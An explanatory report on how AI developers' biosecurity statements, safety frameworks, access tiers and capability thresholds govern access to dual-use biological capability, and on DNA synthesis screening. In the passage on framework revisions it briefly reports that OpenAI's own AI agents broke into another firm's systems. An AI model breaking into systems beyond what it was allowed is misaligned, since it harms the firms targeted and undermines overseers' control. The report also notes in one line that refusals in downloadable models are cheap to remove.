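# AI developers' biosecurity statements and access to dual-use biological capability

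## What is an AI developer's biosecurity statement, and why does biology need one?

An AI developer's biosecurity statement is a published document in which the developer says how it will handle the risk that its models help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such documents. "Biosecurity" here concerns deliberate harm. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines it as preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents, and uses "biosafety" for accidents in legitimate research.

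A developer's rules against biological weapons also determine what biologists may ask its models to do. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work because of the safeguards.

### Dual use

The difficulty is that developing vaccines and drugs can involve working with dangerous microbes and toxins. A live vaccine, such as the one against measles or yellow fever, is a weakened form of the microbe that causes the disease, and a manufacturer has to grow that microbe to make it. *What are whole virus vaccines* (2020), an explainer from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, notes the strict precautions that keep a live virus from escaping and making the plant's workers sick. Anthropic gives the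 example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Biological knowledge, tools and skills are "dual-use" when they serve medicine but could also help someone do harm. A model has a dual-use biological capability when it can help with both. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, that the information used to develop a bioweapon is also used to develop an antidote or a vaccine. A developer can see what a user asks but seldom knows why. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

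Taken broadly, the term covers most of the life sciences, so governments have tried to mark off a smaller part. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness agency, defines that part as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 limited this to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. A broader policy followed in 2024, but an executive order of May 2025 required federal agencies to revise or replace it. No comparable list exists for AI models. Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have not settled which model capabilities create the greatest risk, so each developer has to draw its own boundary.

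### Uplift, for novices and for experts

Developers describe the danger in terms of uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with only their other resources, such as the internet. A model that only repeats a textbook provides very little uplift, because people can already read the textbook in a library.

A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capability as one of three areas of severe risk that the company tracks. Its High level, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is meaningful help to a "novice" in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests, for one of its thresholds, a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models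 of 2023. Fixing a year makes sense because if the comparison moved with the market, each new model would be measured against rivals almost as good, and its uplift would look small while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

The statements share two worries. One is that novices will repeat known harms. Anthropic is concerned that a model could significantly help individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. OpenAI also describes novices as having a basic relevant technical background, so neither company means complete laypeople.

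The other worry is that experts will create something new. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team would normally have to recruit a world-class specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred. If a model could replace that specialist, the team might be able to cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which an AI system designed a novel human pathogen that was then confirmed by experiment, though they think AI is getting closer to this.

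Real cases may fit neither description. A skilled team may only want to make a known agent faster, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists "highly skilled actors" making bioweapons, new or old, as its second concern. Chan and colleagues also expect uplift to vary with training. People with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state programme gains little relative to what it already has, but even a modest improvement could matter more there because the programme can combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

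Withholding step-by-step instructions is a safeguard against novices. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, expects that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme on their own.

### What still stands in an attacker's way

Guerra describes information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

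Laboratory skill is among the most important of these. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, such as how a healthy culture looks or why a procedure that worked last week has stopped working. Chan and colleagues report that controlled experiments have so far shown larger gains from AI on computer-based tasks than at the laboratory bench. They also report a dissenting analysis, according to which the field overstates the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. The dissent deserves some weight, because the randomised bench study they cite used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Laboratory robots may also come to do some of the work that now requires skilled people.

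Materials are a separate obstacle. A genetic sequence on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into a physical molecule. Many laboratories pay commercial companies to do this step, called DNA synthesis, and those companies can check both the order and the customer. In the United States, a general legal duty to check was still only a proposal in spring 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) listed the first serious bipartisan legislation on the subject among the season's main developments. Benchtop synthesis machines weaken these checks because an outside company may never see the order.

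Most people have no motive for a biological attack, but some do. People who work on biological risk told the Financial Times that they think of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose nerve-gas attack on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. In June 2025, OpenAI judged that physical access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

Nobody can measure directly how well these barriers would stop a person using a strong model. Testers can try out a model's hacking ability inside a computer, but an equivalent biological test would require somebody to build the weapon, Guerra said in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same report that scientists do not yet agree on the level of risk. Developers therefore have to decide how much to restrict before they have the evidence,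 knowing that too few restrictions may help an attacker and too many will turn away vaccine researchers. The best argument for publishing a statement is that biologists, security specialists and governments can see which of these errors the developer has chosen to risk, and can object before an accident or an attack happens.

### The documents in which a position appears

No developer keeps its whole position in one place. Six kinds of document matter, and they differ in authorship, audience and permanence.

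| Document | Who writes it, and for whom | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a standing document that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards | The developer's leadership and safety staff, for regulators, critics and employees | The developer issues a new version |
| Policy post: an article on the developer's website | The developer's policy and safety staff, for the public and governments | A later post overtakes it |
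| System card: a report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards | The developer's technical teams, for researchers and customers | The developer corrects it, or writes a new one for the next model |
| Usage policy: the rules for users | The developer, for everyone who uses its products | The developer revises it, and continued use normally counts as acceptance |
| Access contract: terms for a vetted organisation | The developer and the customer, for each other | By agreement or at renewal, largely on the developer's terms |
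| Joint letter: a shared public pledge or appeal | Several developers or scientists, for governments and their peers | No signatory can amend it alone, but any of them can stop acting on it |

The usage policy and the access contract mainly bind the user. Developers make most of their own commitments in documents that they can rewrite, and they often do so. Anthropic describes its safety framework as voluntary and as a living document. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version with a log of the changes.

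Many of the edits only clarify wording, but some change the substance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, contrasts the February 2026 rewrite with Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to alone. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also reworking its Preparedness Framework, after its own AI agents had broken into another firm's systems.

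System cards are more stable because each describes a single model, but developers can still revise them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, OpenAI corrected a biology score in the system card for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original test let the model search the web, while the models it was compared with were tested without web search.

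Policy posts carry no version numbers, so readers have to work out which parts of OpenAI's June 2025 post still hold now that the company has also published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from June 2026, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. A post can also change in meaning while its text stays the same. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models follow the company's Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave, when they handle dual-use requests. On October 29, 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported OpenAI's caution that current models do not yet fully reflect it. Anyone who quotes a biosecurity statement should therefore give its date, and its version if it has one.

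### Four ways to reach a model

A developer can keep a promise about how its model is used only if it still has some control over the model, and that depends on how people access it.

Most people use AI models through a public app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can screen each request and answer, block some of them, close accounts and tighten the safeguards for everyone at once.

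A programming interface, or API, lets other software send requests to the same hosted model. The developer keeps the same technical controls but may know less about the person using the model, because its customer is often a company with its own users. Anthropic has described the app and the API together as general access, under its standard safeguards.

A vetted account tells the developer who the user is, and in return the developer relaxes some restrictions. RAND's Guerra calls this managed access, which means defining precisely who a legitimate user is and then giving that person the strongest tools they need. The vetted user's model may be identical to one offered under another name. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026 to approved organisations only, has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI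 gave it no further training and changed only what it will answer and who may use it. Customers must limit it to authorised staff and have a qualified person review its results before these inform an experiment or a publication. OpenAI can withdraw the account, but it relies on the customer to supervise its own staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme in which the company also pays for access by trusted developers who build tools for public-health defence.

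Once a developer makes a model's weights downloadable, it can enforce almost no limits on the model's use. Anyone can run the model on their own machine, and as Chan and colleagues point out, the developer can monitor use, revoke access and screen outputs only while it hosts the model. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the built-in refusals from such models was cheap and nearly trivial. The developer is left with the choices it makes before release and the terms of a licence.

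### Two meanings of enforcement

In these documents, "enforcement" usually means what a developer does to users who break its rules. OpenAI lists the steps in its June 2025 post. Automated monitors block answers that look unsafe, and a review follows, with human reviewers where necessary. The company may suspend the account, investigate the user and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) adds that OpenAI wants its human reviewers to quickly catch whatever the automated systems miss.

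Developer compliance means that the company itself does what its statement says. A developer can be strict with its users and still skip a test it promised to run. The checks on developers are also weaker than those on users, because developers design most of them. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of its framework, updates its board on these reports every quarter, and has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

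Such checks do find lapses. Anthropic's online log of changes to its framework still includes an account of the company's first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. They do look minor, but outsiders have only Anthropic's own list of lapses and its own judgement of the risk.

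## What do the published statements commit developers to?

Companies' biosecurity statements mix promises with hopes, requests to governments and descriptions of what they already do, often on the same page. Readers need to identify the promises carefully before they can check whether a developer has kept them.

### How to read a commitment

Seven questions help to pick out the promises:

- Who must act?
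- What event triggers the duty?
- What must the company then do?
- By when?
- Who judges whether it has done enough?
- What exceptions are there?
- How could an outsider tell that the company had broken the promise?

Suppose a company wrote, "We will publish the results of our biological tests within 30 days of releasing any model." This would commit the company to a specific action by a fixed deadline after each release, so outsiders could check whether it had complied. If the company wrote only "We take biological risk seriously", no event could show that it had broken its word.

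Most published statements fall between these, and how much they commit a developer to often depends on small words. "May" allows an action without requiring it. "Exploring" and "working on" describe activities that can go on for years without a result. "Appropriate" and "sufficient" leave open who decides. A vague statement can still be sincere, and a company may do far more than it promised, but nobody can hold it to more than the promise.

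### OpenAI's post of June 18, 2025

OpenAI published its June 2025 post because it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level of biological capability. Most of the post describes what the company was already doing. It had consulted specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism, employed people with graduate degrees in biology to create and check test data, and worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on AI's role in laboratory work. To test its safeguards, it was pairing people who are good at breaking them with biologists who can tell whether an answer is dangerous, since few people can do both. It protected its model weights with access controls, monitoring and a programme against insider threats.

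These descriptions cover OpenAI's practices on only one day in June 2025, and OpenAI could drop any of the practices without breaking a promise. The claim that OpenAI had put monitors on every product that used its frontier models is the easiest to disprove, because one unmonitored product would be enough. An outsider would still struggle to identify such a product, since users can't detect a monitor that blocks nothing.

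OpenAI uses permissive language about acting against users, writing for example that it "may" notify the police. Some discretion is sensible, because a student's clumsy question should not automatically be reported to the police. But this wording does not commit OpenAI to any particular response, whatever a user does.

In the post, OpenAI makes a few promises about how its models will behave. It will continue to train them to refuse explicitly harmful requests. For the general public, the models will err on the side of caution with dual-use questions, giving high-level explanations that experts can use but leaving out the detail a novice would need. Outsiders can test these promises better than anything else in the post, because they can question the public product and read the answers.

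OpenAI's most important promise, made in a footnote to its post, is that it will not release a model that reaches the High level until the company is "confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated". This promise applies only once a model has reached that level. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI states an intention, rather than a promise, to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models".

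| Question | No release of a High model without safeguards | Access for vetted institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What triggers the duty? | A model reaches the High level, according to OpenAI's own assessment | Nothing specified |
| What must it do? | Hold the model back, limit who can use it or turn off features until it is confident | Finish developing the rules for access, then grant it |
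| By when? | Before release | No date |
| Who judges? | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI |
| What exceptions are there? | None in the post, but one in the framework behind it | Not specified |
| How could an outsider tell? | By reading the system card, which can show the level and the safeguards but not how confident the leaders were | By seeing whether a programme opens, and to whom |

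The promise about High models depends on OpenAI's own judgement, because the company decides whether a model has reached the High level. OpenAI concedes in the post that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people develop bioweapons. AI Lab Watch objected that the definition of High leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

OpenAI then decides, with no outside vote, whether its safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal leaders, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported when the current framework appeared. Because the commitment depends on how confident OpenAI's leaders are, an outsider trying to prove a breach would have to show that they released a model while doubting that it was safe. The evidence for that would probably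 come from a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

The promise is also limited to release. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI required safeguards before deployment for systems at the High level, and during development only for those at the more extreme Critical level. AI Lab Watch interprets the framework to mean that a High biology model always needs security controls, but needs safeguards against misuse only when OpenAI offers it to people outside the company. OpenAI can therefore build such a model and use it internally without those misuse safeguards.

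OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival laboratory released a high-risk system. This exception appears only in the framework, not in the June post.

OpenAI also writes in the footnote that its safeguards for a High biology model would bar users from gaining expert capabilities. Taken literally, this would rule out the access for vetted institutions that OpenAI describes in the same post. OpenAI presumably meant the bar to apply to the general public, but the footnote makes no exception for vetted institutions.

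A promise of this kind still has some value. It puts testing and safeguards before release, identifies who is responsible for the decision, and gives employees and board members a text to cite when commercial pressure builds. The discretion is also defensible, since no outside standard for "sufficient" safeguards existed and a rigid rule might have become outdated. That defence would be more convincing if the June post had promised to publish the advisory group's recommendation or to let somebody independent review the decision, but it did neither.

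OpenAI's later descriptions of the framework are no firmer. In August 2026, when it announced that a new model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI called the framework a guide for identifying progress and planning the company's response. In a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It adds that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so those practices remain voluntary.

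### From withholding help to offering it

By June 2026, when OpenAI published its biodefense action plan, the company's emphasis had moved from keeping dangerous help away from the public to giving useful help to defenders. The plan defines biological threats to include natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so helping someone develop a flu vaccine counts as biosecurity.

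In the plan, OpenAI commits to supporting experts who work on biological resilience, expanding trusted access, developing safeguards alongside capability, working with institutions that can test and use its tools, and sharing evidence. Nearly all of this concerns benefits and partnerships. In its strongest wording, OpenAI says it "will ensure" that advanced biological capabilities are available to trusted defenders working in the public interest. But OpenAI decides whom to trust, and it gives no date, budget or number of institutions. It says people should judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warning and faster scientific response, but it sets no target for either.

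Several passages that look like commitments are requests to others. OpenAI suggests that governments identify the most important threats, fund places to test the tools and support manufacturing capacity, but it has not promised to do any of these things itself.

The plan explicitly bans only one use, also in a footnote. OpenAI will not approve uses that involve dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The ban covers planning and troubleshooting as well as the experiments themselves. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from EO 14292, a US executive order of May 2025, or any government framework that succeeds it.

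This is the best-designed restriction in the plan, because somebody other than OpenAI defines the forbidden activity. The ban can therefore change without OpenAI revising its text. On July 28, 2026, the White House issued a new policy under the same order. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. Outsiders can read the definition, although they still cannot see what OpenAI's approved users do.

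*Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), a joint statement published in July by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company also owned by Alphabet, takes a similar direction. The two companies group their work into prevention, detection and response. For prevention, they describe a four-step process of identifying threats, testing models, adding safeguards and monitoring use. They do not say which test result would make them hold a model back. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the statement mentions near the end, covers that question.

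The companies also published a longer update. According to AI News (2026), it says that DeepMind has experts attack its safeguards and runs randomised controlled trials to judge whether its Gemini models could help someone overcome obstacles that now stop them. DeepMind trains Gemini to refuse harmful questions while trying not to refuse legitimate science, and analyses usage logs for subtler signs of misuse. It is also discussing with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, how developers should handle risky training data such as virology datasets. These measures are all current practice or work in progress.

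Some of the plans have a timeframe. Over the next six to twelve months, DeepMind intends to widen its partnerships and concentrate on threat intelligence, better tests for AI agents and defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Outsiders can therefore ask in July 2027 what came of these plans, but DeepMind has not said what would count as success, so it could count almost any progress as fulfilling them.

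The most concrete undertakings concern benefits:

- Isomorphic Labs pledged $7 million to a programme for infectious disease research in Asia.
- It has also set up a unit to put its drug-design system to work quickly during an outbreak.
- DeepMind will add protein structures to its public AlphaFold database this year, with priority for those relevant to vaccines and treatments.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory plans to use DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 model to design antibodies, including some against the family of viruses that contains Ebola.

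These commitments include amounts, recipients or products that people can check. The partnerships are harder to verify. The companies say they have more than 15 with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers, but AI News found that only a handful of the partners were named.

Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, stated the clearest restriction in an interview with Axios. She said in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level without "the appropriate mitigations". She added that DeepMind's tests had not yet found a model at that level. Under her promise, as under OpenAI's, the company tests the model, decides whether it has crossed the capability threshold, and decides which safeguards are appropriate.

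Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) explains why the company thought it could safely release one model, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. DeepMind concluded that the model did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available tools of the same kind. A biologist can examine those tools and dispute the conclusion. The comparison is lenient, though, because DeepMind measured the model against current rivals rather than the tools of a fixed year.

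Companies can make firmer promises when a government is their partner. In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. The announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, describes three developers' contributions differently. OpenAI "will provide" £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will work on joint research and "will look to provide" trusted access. Only OpenAI's wording fixes an amount, but its contribution is not cash, and the value of the credits depends on what the company charges for its models.

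### The letter to Congress on DNA synthesis

Many of the same companies also support screening by commercial suppliers of synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate purpose. If something looks wrong, the supplier investigates before shipping the order and may refuse it. The supplier also keeps records so that investigators can trace a dangerous product back to whoever bought the DNA.

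Nucleic acid synthesis screening is older than the current concern about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily, and in 2009 a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on safeguards. In 2024 the US government made it a condition of its life sciences funding that recipients buy from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

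In June 2026, two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune, presented it as a request from AI executives for protection against a threat their own technology had helped create. The letter itself, Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), is more careful. The signatories write that AI systems now beat PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. But they describe the evidence about what this means for current threats as "genuinely mixed", and say that nobody needs a particular view of AI to support screening.

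The signatories want suppliers of synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make it, to check requests for sequences of concern and verify customers before shipping. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences, partly because several orders that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. They want Congress to act in its current session, and suggest that states consider their own rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

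The list of signatories is unusually broad. From the AI companies it includes:

- Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI
- Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta

Executives from DNA suppliers also signed, including the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Other signatories include David Baker, a Nobel laureate who designs proteins; David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist; Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims of rapid AI transformation; and several former US national security officials. Nobody from xAI, Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese AI developer signed.

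The letter does not commit the AI executives to anything. Every duty in it would fall on companies that make DNA or the machines that synthesise it. The executives do not promise to change their models, pay for screening or share what they know about suspicious users. The suppliers, by contrast, are asking Congress to regulate their own industry. This may also suit them commercially, because many large suppliers already pay for screening and a law would force cheaper competitors to do the same. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its own favour.

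In return, the AI companies could have promised that their own agents would order DNA only from suppliers that screen. Neither the letter nor Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), published the same day, includes such a promise. Microsoft's post does point out that AI agents may help less experienced people move from a design on a computer to a physical product, including through DNA suppliers.

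In its Paraphrase Project, Microsoft tested existing screening systems against sequences designed with AI, found weaknesses and helped to fix them. The company also strongly supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), a bipartisan Senate bill that would make screening mandatory. But its post contains no commitment about Microsoft's own models.

DeepMind also supports the bill, and accepts that comparing orders with a list of known threats works less well now that AI can help to design new sequences. AI News reports that DeepMind is exploring whether it could adapt SynthID, its system for marking AI-generated images and text, so that suppliers can recognise AI-designed DNA. This would not identify sequences from models whose developers do not use the marker. In the longer term, DeepMind aims to screen sequences by predicting what they do, which it calls an open technical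 challenge.

The government moved before Congress did. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy for federally funded science. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises its terms, and they answer the seven questions far better than any of the developers' statements:

- People and organisations that receive federal life sciences money must act.
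- Buying synthetic DNA, or a machine to make it, triggers the duty.
- The buyer must use a certified supplier, which in turn must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The rules take full effect in October 2027.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, sets the standards and tests the screening systems.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

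The policy's weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A later administration can also revise the policy, because it is an executive one. S. 3741 and a House bill, H.R. 10197, could extend screening to everyone, but neither had passed by mid-November. The policy may affect other countries sooner than it affects some American buyers. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers could adopt US standards to keep selling to the American market.

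One signatory of the June letter wrote in The Scientist that a regulation without audits or consequences is a voluntary guideline. The AI executives who also signed the letter have asked Congress to hold DNA suppliers to a standard that their own biosecurity statements do not meet.

### Who has published what

Much of the pressure on developers to publish anything dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the threshold at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft,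 Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023. The Seoul commitments added a common promise with a deadline. Each company still sets its own risk thresholds, so it is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has kept its promise not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

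Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed with frameworks in February 2025, and xAI completed one that August. All four cover biological weapons, usually alongside chemical ones. In China, the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that includes biological risk, but it does not bind commercial developers.

Statements devoted to biology are rarer. Anthropic has written about its biology safeguards and disclosed how it used them. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Other companies address biology mainly through joint publications. Amazon and Meta, for example, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members can support its briefs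 without making commitments of their own. The Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, describes how agents could reduce the expertise people need to use specialised biological software.

In the table, "none known" means no public document of that kind is known. The company may still test or restrict its models.

| Developer | Own statement devoted to biology | Safety framework that covers biology | Signed the June 2026 letter |
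|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Post on Fable 5's biology safeguards (2026); disclosure of blocked users (September 2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive |
| OpenAI | June 2025 post; June 2026 action plan | Preparedness Framework | Chief executive and others |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold 3 statement (2024); bioresilience statement (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework | Chief executive and others |
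| Microsoft | June 2026 post, with no promise about its own models | Frontier Governance Framework | Chief executive of Microsoft AI; chief scientific officer |
| Meta | None known | Frontier AI Framework | Chief AI officer |
| xAI | None known | Risk Management Framework | Nobody |
| Amazon | None known | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Nobody |
| Mistral | None known | None known | Nobody |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu | None known | None known | Nobody |

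The number of documents a company has published is a poor guide to how far it has committed itself. Microsoft has a post devoted to biosecurity and xAI has none, yet both make the commitments about their own models in a general safety framework. The gaps for Mistral and Zhipu are more serious than those for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, because Mistral and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, whose deadline for publishing a framework passed in February 2025.

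## What has to be found in a model before access is restricted?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie most of their promises about dangerous biology to a capability threshold, a level of ability that each company defines in its own safety framework. A threshold describes what a model could help somebody do with a real weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the companies run substitute tests, ask experts what the results mean, and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

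### The thresholds

Each company has set two levels. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic uses CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a main "critical capability level" for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the company added a lower "tracked" level in April 2026.

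| Level | What the model could do | Whom the company has in mind | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Give meaningful help in creating known threats | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security for the weights | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat without human intervention | An expert, or anyone who connects the model to laboratory equipment | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
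| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help to make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential, and to use it | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Blocks on dangerous biology for the public, with fuller access for vetted users | Anthropic, with input from outside testers |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | A well-resourced team that lacks such an expert | Further protections, some of which Anthropic introduced before any model reached the level | The same |
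| Google DeepMind: tracked | Give uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | People or groups with low to medium resources | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a review of the risk that remains | An internal body that DeepMind does not name |
| Google DeepMind: critical | Give uplift that adds to the harm expected "at severe scale" | The same | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security for the weights | The same |

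OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Critical level covers two situations. In one, an expert uses the model to develop something new and as dangerous as the worst recognised bioterrorism agents. In the other, the model controls laboratory tools and does all the work itself, so the attacker would need hardly any skill.

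OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as a laboratory study. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

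Google DeepMind defines its critical level by expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model doubled the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 20 a year, whether or not an attack took place. The definition gives no figure for how large the increase has to be, so DeepMind's staff also have to decide that.

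DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. Like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, this keeps rivals' progress from affecting the measurement. When DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If they are, its own release would add little risk. OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases is similar, but it applies only if OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival.

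DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn staff that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer look and a response plan. The plan will usually involve safeguards, but if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. Above the critical level, DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to release. An "appropriate governance function" then approves or rejects the release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, mainly complains that the governance section is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgement.

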